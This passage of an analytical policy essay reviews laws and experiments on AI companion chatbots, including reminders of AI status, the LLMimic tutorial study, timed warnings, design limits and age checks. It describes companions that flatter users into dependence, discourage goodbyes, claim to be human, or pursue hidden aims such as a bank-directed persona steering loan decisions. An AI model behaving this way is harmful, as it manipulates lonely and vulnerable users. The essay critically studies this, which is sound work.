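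Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's paper presents an argument, not an experiment. Their first point fits the finding that an AI label did not make a chatbot more or less persuasive when nearly everyone had already recognised it as AI. However, that experiment measured opinions about policy, while Bores's claim concerns attachment. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them.

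### Three hours is a long time

Many users will rarely see a reminder that appears every three hours. The conversations that increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial lasted about ten minutes at most, so neither the two-hour nor the three-hour reminder would have appeared. Wongbandue's exchange with Big sis Billie was short too. New York's notice at the start of an interaction would reach such users, but it appears when the persona has had the least time to influence them.

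SB 243 doesn't define how long a pause must be to end a "continuing" interaction. A teenager who talks for two hours, closes the app for dinner, and then talks for another two might or might not get a reminder, depending on whether the company counts that as one interaction or two.

Showing the notice more often could make users stop noticing it. The Commission's guidelines warn of this "banner blindness", which is familiar from cookie notices. Someone who uses an AI companion every day would see even New York's first notice several hundred times a year.

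China's rules separate two messages that SB 243 combines. Every two hours, users get a reminder of how long they have been using the service, and this reminder need not mention that the companion is artificial. A separate pop-up tells users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction that the companion is AI. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, the time reminder should be fairly harmless, but the pop-up will go to the people it is most likely to hurt. Bores's view implies that these same people need it most.

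An experiment could test this by randomly assigning users of AI companions to receive a reminder that the companion is an AI, a reminder about time, or neither. It would need to measure both distress soon after each reminder and attachment some weeks later. It would also need to report results for lonely users separately, since the dispute is mainly about them.

### Teaching people how a model works

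Instead of interrupting a conversation, a school or company could prepare people for it. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested LLMimic, a tutorial in which the user plays the part of a language model in training:

1. In pre-training, the player predicts the next word in a text.
2. In fine-tuning, the player answers questions by imitating sample answers.
3. In the last stage, the player is shown two acceptable answers and picks the one that a scoring system prefers.

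Good choices lower an error score or raise a reward, as they would for a real model. In the tutorial, players also produce persuasive messages, such as ones about losing weight, and see how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details.

The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three GPT-4o chatbots. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means and for no stated cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". The researchers counted participants as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the target hotel.

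People who had played LLMimic had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who watched the video (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99, *p* = .045). The number of people persuaded would fall by a smaller percentage than the odds. If half of the video group had been persuaded, the estimate implies about 37% of the LLMimic group would have been. The confidence interval allows anything from about 25% to almost 50%, so the tutorial's benefit could be anywhere from negligible to large.

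It isn't clear why the game worked, if it did. Players rated their own AI literacy 3.8 points higher than people who watched the video did, on a scale from 10 to 70. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so general distrust is an unlikely explanation. In the hotel scenario, players rated the chatbot as more ethical. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, by contrast, found that their intent disclosure made people regard the chatbot as more manipulative.

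Fan and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped people tell good requests from bad ones. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But each combination of tutorial and scenario had only about 45 people, and only some of them paid, so a few large payments could produce these gaps. A tutorial that makes people harder to persuade will also sometimes lead them to reject good advice, and players were less likely than the comparison group to give to the charity at all.

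Participants met the persuasive chatbot in the same session as the lesson, so the experiment can't show whether LLMimic would help someone who talks to Maya six months later. It also didn't measure attachment, and a person can understand how a model learned to write affectionate messages and still look forward to them.

### Warnings at the right moment

A just-in-time warning appears when the conversation calls for it. If Maya began pressing the user for a decision about the loan, a banner could point out the tactic. Timing may matter, since Marsh and Fazio's readers were better protected when they flagged errors while reading than when they were warned beforehand. But those readers did the checking themselves, and a banner that does it for the user might have less effect.

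China's pop-up for dependent users is a warning of this kind. The EU guidelines also expect a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when the conversation suggests the user is confused about this. Both rules rely on software to infer a user's state of mind from what they type, which is hard during role-play. The software could mistake a question about a companion's "life as a spy" for confusion, or a phrase such as "coming home" for part of the story.

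If a company can detect that its chatbot, Maya, is about to send a manipulative message, it could block the message instead of warning the user. A warning makes more sense when it comes from someone who can't change the message, such as the maker of a browser or phone, or when the problem is how the user is reacting.

### Limits on what a persona may do

Design rules change the conversation itself, so they don't depend on users reading or remembering anything. Article 19 of China's measures is the rule that most closely matches experimental evidence. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold them back by continuing the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments showed that continuing the conversation in this way does keep people talking. Article 19 mentions requests by button, voice or keyword, so its protection may depend on whether "I think I'll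 log off now" counts as a keyword.

China's measures also forbid companies from flattering users to the point of dependence, manipulating them into unreasonable decisions, or making the replacement of human contact a goal of the service. These rules fit the evidence on sycophancy and relationship-seeking, but checking compliance with them would be much harder than checking for an exit button. Another article requires companies to give notice before closing a service, but it would not clearly have covered Replika's 2023 update, which changed people's companions without closing the service.

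California considered a similar restriction and dropped it. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required reminders for all users and reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The final law kept a narrower reminder requirement but removed the limit on engagement tactics, even though the experimental evidence is stronger for the effects of those tactics than for the effects of reminders.

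New York's S9051B goes further for children. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law bars designs that pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or engage in lewd conversation with minors. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy (2026) adds in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a company could have to pay damages, shut the chatbot down or destroy data.

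Across all these laws, companies keep a lot of freedom with adults:

| Component | What the rules address | What companies can still do with adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording and appearance | In the EU, a human profile picture makes it harder to skip the notice | Names, photographs, casual messages, typing dots |
| Voice and body | The EU guidelines recommend a spoken notice at the start of a call | Lifelike voices, hesitations, faces |
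| Relationship-building | China bans some engagement tactics | Warmth, shared memories, and outside China most ways of discouraging a goodbye |
| Stated identity | Every jurisdiction requires some disclosure | Keep quiet about what the company has told the chatbot to achieve |
| Fictional frame | The EU and California exempt some game characters | Present an open-ended companion as fiction |

Leaving names and photographs unrestricted probably does little harm, because they have had small or undetectable effects on trust. Leaving voice unrestricted is a more serious gap. The hesitant, human-sounding calls to truck drivers still increased interest in the load even when they opened with an AI disclosure, so a spoken notice may leave much of a realistic voice's influence in place.

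A ban on claims of human feelings or a human past would address relationship-building more directly. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking model, so a company could remove Maya's invented childhood and still have a companion near that peak. No one knows how much attachment would fall if a law removed only such claims.

None of the notice rules requires a company to disclose its chatbot's goal, although in an experiment, disclosing the goal reduced persuasion and an AI label did not. The EU guidelines come closest. Under them, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating, should disclose whom they are acting for. If that applied to Maya, the user might learn that Maya was acting for a bank, but not that the bank had told it to discourage family loans.

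### Children, age checks and adults left out

China bars virtual partners and relatives for all minors and requires a parent's consent before children under 14 use other emotional companions. Character.AI's earlier move from open-ended chat to Stories for teenagers rests on a similar idea, that the type of product matters more than the label on it. In September 2026, California enacted legislation that, according to Levy, makes chatbot developers assess the risks to children and undergo independent audits. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the package also limits chatbot sessions.

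Age limits require age checks. LaCasse reports that under New York's law, companies must offer several ways to verify age, at least one of them without government identification, and delete the data afterwards. Adults who don't want to verify their age will get the version for children. Bot Mutiny reads the bill as covering chatbots in general, not only companions, so this could affect many people who have no interest in AI companions.

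Using age as the dividing line also leaves out vulnerable adults such as Wongbandue, who was 76. Once a New Yorker in his condition proved his age, the law would no longer protect him from a chatbot pretending to be human. The EU's rule that a chatbot must, when asked, disclose that it is an AI applies to both adults and children, and it would interfere very little with people who already know their companion is an AI.

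Fiction makes that kind of rule harder to apply. Suppose a 15-year-old playing a fantasy game asks the innkeeper whether he is human, and he replies that he is human, not an elf. A strict reading would forbid that reply. But if regulators exempted everything said in character, a company could call Maya a character too. One solution would be to let the innkeeper answer in character when the question is part of the story, but have the game answer honestly when the player is sincerely asking about the software. This again depends on the software being able to distinguish the two cases.

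Companies may also challenge limits on what a chatbot can say as limits on speech, a question the Florida court left open in Garcia's case. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, although Congress has done little to regulate it. States can still enforce existing laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Such suits can punish a company, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

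Legislators have not arranged to learn as much from their own rules as they could. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow on suicide. Those figures won't show whether anyone became less dependent after a reminder. Researchers could learn more from New York's law by surveying teenagers there and in neighbouring states before and after January 1, 2027, and comparing how their chatbot use, friendships and wellbeing change. The comparison will work only if companies keep the old features in the neighbouring states, and researchers have less than four weeks left to collect the first round of answers.
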